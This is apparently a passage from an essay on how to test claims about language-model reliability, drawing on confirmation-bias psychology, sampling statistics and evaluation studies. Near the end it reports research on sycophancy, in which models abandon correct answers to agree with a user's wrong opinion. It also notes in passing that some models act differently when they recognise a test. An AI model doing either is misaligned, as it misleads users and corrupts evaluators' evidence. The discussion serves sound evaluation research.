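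An *underclaim* puts H inside T, as in Wason's task. Suppose the claim is that the model can read English contracts but not French ones, when it can read both. Every success on an English contract agrees with the claim, however many the evaluator tries. Only testing the model on a French contract can show that the stated limit is wrong.

People who use the model are unlikely to make that attempt. Klayman and Ha describe a similar problem, analysed by Einhorn and Hogarth in 1978, in which a university panel selects graduate students. The panel sees how the students it admits turn out, but it can learn how rejected applicants would have done only by admitting some it expects to fail. It therefore tightens its criteria after bad admissions but gets no evidence when they are too strict. A law firm that uses a model only for contracts it trusts the model to handle is in the same position. It will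 add a restriction after each embarrassing failure, and may keep that restriction long after a better model has made it unnecessary.

### A model that succeeds 95% of the time

The usual advice to prefer positive tests assumes a rare property, but for many current models and tasks, success is common. Suppose that a model succeeds on 95% of the tasks in some domain, and that its developer claims success on 95% of them and lists the other 5% as beyond it. Suppose also that the model unexpectedly manages a fifth of the tasks on that list, so z− is 0.2. Then:

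z+ = 0.2 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.0105

Suppose the developer claims that the model can do 9,500 of 10,000 tasks and lists the other 500 as too hard. The model does succeed on 9,500 tasks, but 100 of them are on the too-hard list, so it fails on 100 of the claimed tasks. An evaluator who draws tasks at random from the too-hard list needs about five of these negative tests to find an error. Finding one with positive tests, which draw from the claimed tasks, takes about 95.

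A z− of 0.2 also assumes that the developer is good at predicting failures. If the developer had picked the 500 hard tasks at random, the model would succeed on 95% of them and fail on 5% of the claimed tasks. Negative tests would still falsify 19 times as often as positive ones, because that ratio depends only on the 95% success rate. Random picking may be closer to what people can do unaided. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an experiment by Carlini in which people were only marginally better than chance at predicting what GPT-4, a 2023 model, would get right.

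*People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination* (Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2014) examined whether people change how they test when a property is common. The researchers asked 180 people to sort 64 drawings of plankton into those rich in a fictional substance and those poor in it, and told each person that 25%, 50% or 75% of the plankton were rich. People could request a labelled example of either kind. Most asked for roughly equal numbers of each, but those who had a preference tended to prefer whichever kind was in the minority, even when that meant asking for the poor plankton. This shift was statistically significant only in high-scoring rounds.

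Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors (2016) found in *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search* that people asked for less positive evidence as hypotheses became larger, and were more likely to ask for negative evidence when hypotheses were large. So at least some people can give up positive testing when it stops being useful. The task differs somewhat from Wason's, though, because people asked for known members of a category instead of proposing their own cases.

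Klayman and Ha suggest that people would also redescribe the problem. If 80% of a population had some disease, researchers would start studying immunity. Similarly, when a model nearly always succeeds, evaluators can form hypotheses about its failures, such as "it fails on handwritten amendments". A contract with a handwritten amendment is a positive test of that hypothesis but a negative test of a claim that lists handwriting as a limit.

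Correct predictions of failure are also better evidence that a developer understands the model. McKenzie makes the point with a weather forecaster in San Diego, where it rarely rains. A correct forecast of sunshine is unimpressive, because someone who knew only that San Diego is sunny would usually get it right. A correct forecast of rain is much harder to get by luck. A developer who predicts success for a model that succeeds 95% of the time will likewise nearly always be right, and needs to predict some failures correctly to show any knowledge of the model's limits.

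Someone who relies on the model still needs positive tests, because the errors that negative tests find quickly are the less harmful ones. A user who follows the developer's advice gives the model the 9,500 claimed tasks and does the rest some other way. The user doesn't expect the 100 failures among the claimed tasks, and one of them might be a wrong termination date in a contract that nobody checks again. The 100 unexpected successes only mean that the user did some unnecessary work.

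Klayman and Ha advise testers to consider which errors matter most as well as which test falsifies more often. A personnel director who worries mainly about hiring incompetent people should check up on those hired. A doctor screening for a serious infectious disease should worry more about missed cases, and so should re-examine people who tested negative. Most claims about useful capabilities resemble the hiring case. A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network, resembles the disease case. An unexpected success is then the more serious error, so the evaluator has to test the model on the task it supposedly cannot do.

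### Where to aim positive tests

Random positive testing is a slow way to find the errors that hurt users. A tester can find them faster by starting with known failures and checking whether the claim covered them. Klayman and Ha call this a negative target test, because the tester selects a case known to lie outside T. In the example, the model fails on 500 tasks, and 100 of them are in the claimed set. One known failure in five therefore contradicts the claim, compared with one random positive test in 95. Both methods find the same 100 errors.

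This kind of check is easy to overlook, as another of Wason's puzzles shows. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and the task is to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the cards to turn over are A and 7. McKenzie reports that typically fewer than 10% of people choose that pair, and that the most common choice is A and 2.

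"If a contract is in English, the model finds the termination date" has the same form as the card rule. Running the model on an English contract is like turning over the A. Checking the language of a contract that the model got wrong is like turning over the 7. Checking how many of the model's successes were in English is like turning over the 2, and can't contradict the claim.

The method needs known failures, such as those found in user complaints or corrections, but failures that look plausible may never be recorded. An evaluator without good records can try to predict where in the claimed set the model will fail. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests programs called assessors, which predict whether a model will succeed on a particular question before the model sees it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* mentions an earlier assessor that screened out nearly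 half of a system's failures. If an assessor flagged 500 of the 9,500 claimed tasks, including half of the 100 failures, an evaluator testing the flagged tasks would find a failure about every ten tests.

The tests also need to include each task that the claim covers. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied greatly between prediction tasks on the same dataset, and that success on some fields often did not carry over to others. Success at finding termination dates would therefore be weak evidence that a model can find liability limits in the same contracts. The paper also found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance.

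If a claim allows some failures, the evaluator should look for places where the failure rate might be well above the allowed rate. Klayman and Ha show that when even the best hypothesis makes some errors, the average change in the tester's belief is proportional to the expected failure rate minus the unavoidable rate. They add that a tester could replace the unavoidable rate with a "good enough" standard, which for a claim of 95% success is a 5% failure rate.

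Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model meets the 95% rate on scanned contracts or manages only 75%. One failure would lower the evaluator's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 17%, and one success would raise it to about 56%. A failure changes confidence more but is less likely, so each outcome contributes five percentage points to a total expected change of ten. On clean typed contracts, where the only serious alternative to 95% might be 94%, the expected change from one test is half a point. Both are positive tests, but the expected change in confidence is about 20 times as large for a scanned contract.

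A badly chosen positive test may be worthless. In studies of how people judge personality, subjects testing whether someone was an extrovert often asked what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers, so the question can't separate them. Klayman and Ha blame the choice of question rather than positive testing itself, since a positive test such as asking a suspected introvert "Are you shy?" can be informative. Likewise, a contract that almost any model could read is not a severe test of the claim.

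Even well-aimed positive tests can't reveal an underclaim. McKenzie, following later work by Klayman, argues that Wason's students erred by forgetting this when they judged their results. They could have tested only triples that increased by two and correctly concluded that all of those obeyed the rule. They went wrong by announcing that no other triples would. Likewise, an evaluator who has tested a model only on English contracts can report how it did on them, but needs to try some French ones before saying that the model can't read French.

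## The view that a found failure does not refute a reliability claim

In Wason's task, one contrary answer is enough to discard a hypothesis, because the rule has no exceptions and the experimenter never misjudges a triple. An evaluator who finds a contract that the model gets wrong has weaker evidence, because the developer can reply that a 99% success rate allows for some failures, or that the model has the ability and something else caused the error.

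### A rate allows exceptions

A model that is right 99% of the time will fail about three times, on average, in a test of 300 random cases. It will fail at least once in about 95% of such tests (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951), and an evaluator who rejected the 99% claim at the first failure would wrongly reject it in all of those. Seven or more failures would be real evidence against the claim, since such a model fails that often in only about 3% of tests.

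The same arithmetic limits what a perfect result can establish. If the evaluator sees no failures in n random cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the q that solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every case. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 cases, it is about 1%.

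*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this bound to a program that uses language models to translate ordinary descriptions into a formal engineering notation and correct the output until a checker finds no errors. All 604 attempts succeeded, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. The bound applies only to the mix of prompts and models tested.

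*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a 0.5% failure rate has only about a 22% chance of passing 299 cases in a row, the number needed to support a claim of "below 1%". An evaluator who requires a clean record will therefore reject most models that comfortably meet the claim. To avoid this, the evaluator has to run a larger test that allows a few failures.

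Doctors have the same problem with complications that no patient has yet suffered. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. OpenAI added a similar warning about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication.

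### Failures that someone went looking for

Suppose a critic publishes a list of 100 contracts that a model got wrong. The list could look the same whether the critic found them by drawing 10,000 contracts at random or only 200. The failure rate would be about 1% in the first case, which is what a claim of 99% reliability predicts, and about 50% in the second, which refutes the claim.

If the critic searched for failures instead of drawing contracts at random, even knowing the total number of prompts tried doesn't give a failure rate. Finding 100 failures in 10,000 prompts suggests that failures are rare even for someone trying to find them, so the rate in ordinary use is probably below 1%, by an unknown amount. Finding 100 in 200 may only mean that the critic found one weak spot and kept testing it.

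Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, measured how much a search can change the observed failure rate. Their program asks questions about a meeting transcript, and a judge model scores the answers. Like ProbeLLM, it uses earlier results to choose its next questions. With up to 200 questions per transcript, 7.1% of the answers failed, compared with 2.9% when the program chose the kinds of question at random. Both versions found about the same number of failures in the first round, and the gap widened as results came in. Even 2.9% may not be the rate in ordinary use, because the random version still wrote questions to test demanding kinds of reasoning.

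The team then pooled 1,047 questions that at least one of three models had failed. GPT-5.2-chat failed 32.4% of the pool, compared with 5.2% of the questions in its own search. About half of that 32.4% comes from how the team built the pool, since roughly 177 of the questions were included because GPT-5.2-chat had already failed them.

An evaluator can estimate a model's failure rate from a search if they know how the search chose its cases. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes the standard correction, importance sampling, in which the evaluator tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then gives them less weight. Suppose scans make up 10% of a law firm's contracts, and the evaluator tests 200 random scans and 200 random typed contracts. The model fails on 30 scans (15%) and one typed contract (0.5%). The raw failure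 rate is 31 in 400, or almost 8%. Weighted by the firm's mix of contracts, it is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 2%. In an adaptive search that follows up on the failures it finds, the evaluator usually doesn't know the proportions needed for this correction.

The mix of questions differs between users, so the same model can have several failure rates. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions were like those in the first test and the rest like those in the second, about 87% of the answers would be right. With the opposite mix, about 59% would be right.

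Zhao separates *debug testing*, which looks for faults to fix, from *acceptance testing*, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Adams's study of nine large IBM software products illustrates why a count of faults can't replace an estimate of the failure rate. About a third of the faults he recorded would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. In Zhao's illustration, fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

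Some developers report the two kinds of test separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists challenging prompts and representative prompts as different evaluations. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. It built those prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly.

Failures found by searching can still reveal recurring patterns with a common cause, which Huang and colleagues call *failure modes*. Khairy and colleagues sorted the failures they found into eight categories. In the largest, which held 27% of the total, the assistant had turned a vague remark into a confident factual claim. A developer can try to fix this error without knowing how often the assistant makes it.

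A search for failures can also identify a type of contract to test properly. If it finds failures on contracts with handwritten amendments, the evaluator can draw a fresh random sample of such contracts and estimate the failure rate. A high rate would refute a claim of 95% success on every type of English contract, but might not refute a claim of 95% success overall. If the developer claims that a model *never* reveals a client's bank details, one valid failure refutes the claim, however the evaluator found it.

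### A random sample of conjectures

Language models have disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, but we also can't infer from a list of breakthroughs how often a model succeeds when given an open problem. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) therefore chose problems at random in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and used language models to filter out those that were already settled or mentioned only as background, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers with equal probability and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

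Three models tried the conjectures in turn. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts. The prompts asked for a proof or a counterexample and gave no problem-specific mathematical hints.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
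| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| All three | 200 | 70 | 55 | 75 |

The models proposed solutions to 62.5% of the sample, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A new instance of the model that wrote each solution then reviewed it, and 84% of the solutions passed. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of newly solved problems, because the solver and the reviewer may make the same mistakes and later preprints had already settled nine of the conjectures the models proved.

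Many of the counterexamples were also less impressive than they sound. Of the first two models' counterexamples that passed review, about 60% were stock examples a specialist would try early. One answer refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element, and another used a graph with a single vertex. Some answers included a note that they refuted the conjecture exactly as written, and suggested an amendment that would save it. In these cases the mathematicians had probably left out a condition they took for granted, and their intended conjecture may still be true.

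### Blaming something other than the ability

A model's failure can also come from the test. Linguists and psychologists separate *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, its use on a particular occasion. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the question. For a language model, they list prompt format, tokenization, context length and limits on the output as possible causes of such a failure.

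The best-known example is counting the r's in "strawberry", which many models got wrong. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, explain that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a problem of perception. In their view, a failure justifies denying that a model has a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity.

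The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict that a model will find the termination date in a particular contract, the evaluator has to assume that the model is able to find such dates, that the question is clear, that the model received the whole contract and had enough room to answer, and that the answer key is right. If the model fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

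Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 990 of 1,000 contracts, but the key is wrong on 2% of them. The evaluator will mark about 20 right answers as wrong, in addition to the 10 real failures. The model will score about 97%, a claim of 99% reliability will look false, and about two out of three recorded failures will be mistakes in the key.

Automatic judges cause similar trouble. When Khairy and colleagues validated their judge, 85% of the answers it marked as failures really were failures. But they had deliberately degraded many of the answers in that validation set. Real failures were much rarer in the search, so false alarms probably made up a larger share of the answers the judge marked as failures there. The team treats the 124 pooled questions that five models all failed as its hardest subset, but a judge that is wrong about a question could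 also fail every model on it.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a model from educational testing that quantifies these possibilities. It gives each question a *slip* probability, the chance that someone with the skill gets it wrong, and a *guess* probability, the chance that someone without the skill gets it right. Suppose the slip probability is 5%, the guess probability is 20%, and the evaluator is 90% confident that the language model has the skill. One failure lowers that confidence to 36%, and a second, independent failure lowers it to about 3%. If the slip probability is instead 70%, as it might be for counting letters hidden inside tokens, one failure lowers the evaluator's confidence only from 90% to 89%.

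But the second failure has to be independent of the first, and Jo and Wilson argue that a language model's slips usually aren't random. They vary systematically with phrasing, sampling settings and earlier conversation. If a particular wording confuses a model, repeating it will probably produce the same failure and add little evidence.

The cause an evaluator assigns to a failure also depends on the evaluator's theory. Jo and Wilson analysed the same answers from seven models in several ways. In one analysis, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for poor results on a film-recommendation task, so the models got low marks for it. Another analysis added world knowledge as a possible cause, and the models' marks for social reasoning rose markedly.

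### Controls

An evaluator can often separate these causes by changing one assumption at a time.

| Suspected cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Wording | Ask the same question in several ways |
| Chance | Repeat the identical prompt many times |
| Tokenization | Put spaces between the letters, so that the model receives them separately |
| Output format or length | Raise the limit, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers |
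| Wrong answer key | Have experts answer the question without seeing the key or the model's answer |

Wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

Repeating a prompt matters after a pass as well as after a failure. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small model given the same safety prompts many times failed about 5.5% of the time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing a single try, but a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 tries.

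How far these explanations excuse a failure depends on what the developer claimed. "The model can count" is a claim about competence, and tokenization may be a good defence of it. "The model finds the termination date in 95% of English contracts" is a claim about performance. Under that claim, a wrong date counts as an error even if tokenization caused it, because the lawyer still has the wrong date. If some phrasings of the question cause errors, those errors count in proportion to how often lawyers use those phrasings. Only a fault in the test itself, such as a wrong answer key or a shorter output limit than real users have, can excuse a failure under a performance claim.

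### What a claimant should commit to in advance

A developer who can blame every failure on performance has made a claim that no test could contradict, and Popper objected to such claims. The statistical defence can be abused in the same way. If the developer never says which contracts the 95% refers to, they can dismiss any failure as one of the permitted exceptions or as a case that nobody would meet in practice.

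Grzankowski and colleagues compare some model failures to human cognitive biases. People sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, yet psychologists don't conclude that people can't reason about probability. They attribute the error to shortcuts people use in particular contexts. A developer who defends a model this way should likewise be able to say in which contexts it will fail.

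An excuse for a failure is credible if the predictions that follow from it turn out to be right. If tokenization explains the miscounted letters, the model should do better when spaces separate them, and should have less trouble counting the items in a list. If the model still fails, the excuse is probably wrong, and the failures count against the claim that the model can count.

The best protection is to settle the terms before testing. Zhao gives a hypothetical claim for a customer-support model that answers billing questions. It specifies the customers, treats one billing dispute as the unit, and counts only failures at or above a stated severity, such as materially wrong advice. The buyer accepts the model only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures is below 2.5%. The claim applies to one version of the service, for a limited time. Zhao adds that the specification must state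 how to classify unfinished conversations and whether passing the customer to a human is acceptable.

With those terms, the developer can calculate how many disputes to test. A plan that allows no serious failures requires 119 randomly chosen disputes, and a plan that allows one requires 188. Either plan is sound if the developer chooses it before testing. A developer who runs 119, sees a failure and then extends the test to 188 gives a bad model two chances to pass.

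Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state the assumptions behind a score: what a higher score is supposed to mean, what skills the questions require, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. Evaluators who used only one wording would have to say so, and readers would then know that the test had not ruled out wording as a cause of failure.

Whoever claims that the model is reliable also needs a rule for discarding bad questions. The person applying the rule should not know which questions the model passed, and should check a sample of its successes as well as its failures. Checking only the failures would remove questions whose wrong answer keys lowered the model's score but keep those whose wrong keys raised it.

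## The view that an agreeable respondent breaks the analogy

Asking a question in several ways controls for its wording only if the versions don't all suggest the same answer. If they all suggest the answer the evaluator hopes for, an agreeable model may give that answer every time, and the evaluator will mistake the model's consistency for reliability.

Nothing Wason's students wrote could change the rule they were trying to find. A model's answer, however, may depend on what the user hopes to hear and may change if the user objects, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. On this view, interviewing a person is a better precedent for evaluating a model, because an interviewer's questions can influence the answers.

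### Interviewers who found what they were looking for

In the classic experiment, reported in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (1978), Snyder and Swann gave 58 women at the University of Minnesota a description of a typical extrovert or introvert. Each woman chose 12 questions from a list of 26 for an interview to find out whether another student, supposedly waiting in another room, matched the description. A panel of student raters judged 11 of the 26 to be questions people would typically ask someone they already knew to be an extrovert, such as "In what situations are you most talkative?" They judged ten to be questions for a known introvert, such as what the person disliked about loud parties, and the other five to be neutral.

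Women chose more of the questions that matched the trait they were testing for, whether extroversion or introversion. Their choices were much the same whether the experimenter presented the description as the other student's test result or merely as a familiar type of person. In a further study, the choices hardly changed when women learned that only seven of the 30 members of the other student's sorority were extroverts. Offering a $25 prize for the most informative set of questions made no difference either. Only two of the 30 people planned equal numbers of extrovert and introvert questions, and one of them won the prize.

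Snyder and Swann then had 40 new interviewers ask 40 strangers their chosen questions over microphones and headphones. The experimenter's only instruction to the strangers was to be open, candid and informative. Twelve judges who knew nothing about the hypotheses listened to recordings of the answers without the questions. They rated people as more extroverted, confident, poised and energetic if the interviewer had been testing for extroversion. The interviewers were randomly assigned their hypotheses, so the difference probably came from the questions. The evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.04 for the ten ratings combined.

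The judges' error is the most important finding for the comparison with language models. Wason's students collected accurate evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it, so an impartial reader of their records could have corrected them. In the interviews, the evidence itself had changed, so it misled impartial judges too. Giving a model's answers to an independent marker therefore doesn't protect an evaluator from this kind of error.

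### Loaded questions and informative ones

Critics objected that the list pushed people towards bad questions, such as what the respondent would do to liven up a party, which Klayman and Ha criticized. Swann and Giuliano (1987), in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, call such questions constraining. The question presupposes that the respondent sometimes livens up parties, and the ordinary rules of conversation encourage the respondent to accept this.

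Swann and Giuliano had 49 students write their own questions, and the students still asked more about a trait when testing for it than when testing for its opposite. But none of their questions was as constraining as those on the original list. A typical one asked whether the person would be inclined to liven up a party, which the person could answer with a no. In a second experiment, only students with strong evidence for their belief preferred highly constraining questions. Similarly, an evaluator already convinced that a model can read contracts may ask how it finds the termination date without first asking whether it can.

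Other critics argued that people prefer *diagnostic* questions, whose answers are much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Bassok and Trope (1984) offered people questions of high and low diagnostic value about a trait and its opposite. People preferred the more diagnostic questions in every condition. They favoured questions about the tested trait only if they had read a description of that trait and not of its opposite. Leyens, Dardenne and Fiske (1998), in *Why and under what circumstances is a hypothesis-consistent testing strategy preferred in interviews*, found that interviewers chose diagnostic questions more often than leading ones, but also favoured questions that matched the hypothesis, especially when the aim was to show empathy.

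People seem to manage this best when someone has already worked out what each answer would mean. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) compares two earlier experiments. In the first, people had to identify an invisible creature as a Glom or a Fizo, using a table of how common various features were in each species. The table showed that 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wore hula hoops, whereas 28% of Gloms and 32% of Fizos ate iron ore. People sensibly preferred to ask about features like hula hoops, which differed more between the species.

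In the second experiment, 65 advanced medical students considered a patient with a rash and learned that 84% of people with disease A have a rash. They could uncover one more figure before deciding between disease A and disease B. The useful figure was the percentage of people with disease B who have a rash, because the 84% alone can't distinguish the two diseases. Only 11 students chose the useful figure in both of the problems they tried. An evaluator who asks a model whether it can do something is in a similar position. Capable models may usually say yes, but the evaluator also needs to know how often incapable models say yes.

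### What a habit of saying yes does to the evidence

Sacchi, Rusconi and colleagues (2014) note in *Effects of asymmetric questions on impression formation* that psychologists no longer consider positive testing enough by itself to produce confirmation bias, because the answer to a positive test can still be no.

In *Hypothesis Confirmation*, Zuckerman and colleagues (1995) had people question each other about personality traits. The questioners mostly asked about features they would expect if their hypothesis were true, and the respondents said yes more often than no. Together, these two habits produced answers that fitted whatever hypothesis was being tested, and the questioners drew conclusions that favoured it. More diagnostic answers made the bias worse, because the questioners drew stronger conclusions from answers that already leaned towards the hypothesis. Choosing better questions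 therefore does not fully remove the bias.

Swann and Giuliano cite an experiment by Wyer and colleagues that shows how strong the tendency to say yes might be. People said yes 82% of the time to questions where a yes suggests extroversion, such as whether they thought they were popular, and 74% of the time to questions where it suggests introversion, such as whether they ever felt awkward. But almost anyone could truthfully admit to having felt awkward, so a habit of saying yes may not explain all of these answers.

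The *likelihood ratio* of a model's answer to "can you do X?" is the probability of that answer if the model is capable divided by its probability if the model is incapable. A ratio of 1 means the answer is no evidence either way, as Nickerson explains. Suppose a capable model says yes 90% of the time and an incapable one says yes 20% of the time. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5. A no is eight times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one (80% against 10%).

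If half of all answers become yes regardless of the truth and the other half stay as they were, the capable model answers yes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% of the time, and the incapable one 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the time. The table also shows the opposite question, "do you fail at X?", assuming that the models' honest answers to it are reversed.

| Question and answer | Capable | Incapable | Weight of the answer | Weight without the habit |
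|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you do X?" Yes | 95% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 for capability | 4.5 to 1 for |
| "Can you do X?" No | 5% | 40% | 8 to 1 against | 8 to 1 against |
| "Do you fail at X?" Yes | 55% | 90% | 1.6 to 1 against | 8 to 1 against |
| "Do you fail at X?" No | 45% | 10% | 4.5 to 1 for | 4.5 to 1 for |

An evaluator who starts out undecided should be 82% confident in the model after a yes from a respondent without a habit of agreeing, but only 61% confident after a yes from a respondent with it. A no lowers confidence to 11% in both cases, but the respondent with the habit says no half as often.

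An evaluator who tries to falsify the claim by asking the model about its failures will collect many false admissions. When asked whether it fails, a capable model without the habit of agreeing answers yes 10% of the time, and the habit raises this to 55%. In Wason's task, a student who looked for contrary evidence could trust the evidence they found.

Asking both questions works better. If the habit of agreeing affects each answer independently, a yes to "can you do X?" and a no to "do you fail at X?" favour capability by about 7 to 1. Two yeses are almost no evidence either way about the capability, because capable and incapable models give them about equally often. But they reveal the habit, since the two answers contradict each other.

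Evaluators also need to consider how informative each answer is, not just count the answers. Suppose a model answers eight independent "can you do X?" questions with six yeses and two noes. If the model had no habit of agreeing, these answers would favour capability by about 130 to 1 (4.5⁶/8²). With the habit, they favour incapability by about 4 to 1. Sacchi and colleagues found signs that people forming impressions of others respond more to how often an answer occurs than to how informative each answer is. Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992), in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, similarly found that people could be better at choosing informative questions than at using the answers.

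The calculation assumes that capable and incapable models are equally in the habit of agreeing. But according to Messick's *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (1966), psychologists first thought of acquiescence as a tendency to agree with items that people don't know how to answer. If only the incapable model has the habit, a yes favors capability by 1.5 to 1 (90% against 60%), and a no favors incapability by 4 to 1 (40% against 10%) instead of 8 to 1.

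### Tests with an answer key

Most capability evaluations have the model do a task rather than asking whether it can. For example, an evaluator might give it a contract, ask for the termination date and compare the answer with a key. A tendency to say yes doesn't help the model find the date, and a plainly worded question doesn't hint at which date the evaluator expects. The analogy with interviews is therefore weak for these tests. It is much stronger when the evidence is what a model reports about itself, such as a statement that it can read French contracts or that it has checked every clause.

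A model can still agree with the user when a question has a known answer, but researchers can then measure how this affects its accuracy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models 42,000 factual questions with short, definite answers. They asked each question alone, then with a user's correct opinion, then with an incorrect one, and they phrased the opinions in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate with the correct opinion and least accurate with the incorrect one.

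Average accuracy fell most, from 57% to 28%, when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong. Part of that drop may come from models taking the question literally, since the user has just said what "we" think. But accuracy also fell by 16 percentage points when the user attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert and asked for the model's own view. Users' opinions moved the answers about as much whether or not the users claimed to be experts. Incorrect opinions had less effect on larger models than on smaller ones.

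An evaluator who includes the expected answer in the question may therefore overstate what the model can do. Including a wrong answer may cause a failure that the plain question would not. If the claim is about ordinary use, such failures count only to the extent that lawyers write prompts like "I think it's 1 March, but please check".

Yes-or-no questions need extra care even when there is an answer key, because a model that always says yes will score 80% if yes is the right answer to 80% of the questions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, avoid this by scoring the questions whose answer is yes separately from those whose answer is no. They report the lower accuracy, which they call the competence floor. One small model, Qwen3 0.6B, was right on 55% of the questions overall but had a floor of about 10%, because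 it nearly always said yes.

### Do language models say yes too often?

The argument so far assumes that language models share the human tendency to say yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, with nearly 38,000 versions of questions about legal texts. A neutral version might ask whether a clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether it was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. A model that tends to say yes should call more clauses valid when asked "Is this clause valid?" than when asked the neutral question.

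In English, the opposite happened. Turning the neutral question into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option, such as "void", by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", even when "no" signals agreement. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

The counts for the "do you disagree" version don't fit that conclusion well. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral English version, so it should have said no to "do you disagree" just as often. It said no only 1,476 times, which is too few rather than too many, and the other four models also said no too few times. In every English rewording, the models moved from the first option to the second. The neutral question always listed the options in the same order, so a preference for whichever option comes first could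 also explain the results. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, makes the related criticism that Braun's one-directional design can't separate a preference for the word no from a tendency to disagree.

Hasan and colleagues can separate them better, because yes is the right answer to some of their questions and no to others. They used 14,320 prompts, including questions about whether it follows that someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They measured bias by subtracting accuracy where no is right from accuracy where yes is right. Among 29 models, it ranged from 84 percentage points towards yes to 66 towards no. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards yes by 10 points, while Claude Opus 4.7, from the same developer, leaned towards no by 25. The team turned off extended reasoning where it could, so these figures describe quick answers.

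An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model says yes too often, and should measure the habit in the model under test. If half of a model's answers become no regardless of the truth, a yes to "can you do X?" keeps its full weight of 4.5 to 1, but the weight of a no falls from 8 to about 1.6. The habit of saying yes may also be much weaker than in these examples. Braun cites an estimate of about 10% for people, and if 10% of a model's answers became yes regardless of the truth, the weight of a yes would fall only from 4.5 to 3.25.

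### Questions that reveal the hoped-for answer

Sycophancy is harder to correct than a consistent bias toward yes or no, because its direction depends on what the user seems to want. Asking about failures instead of successes won't balance the results if cues in each prompt reveal which answer the evaluator wants.

People in experiments are sometimes agreeable respondents too. In *The good-subject effect*, someone working with the researchers told each of 100 participants what the experiment was supposedly meant to show. The participants tended to behave in ways that confirmed it, depending partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. This resembles sycophancy more than acquiescence, because they were responding to a particular hypothesis.

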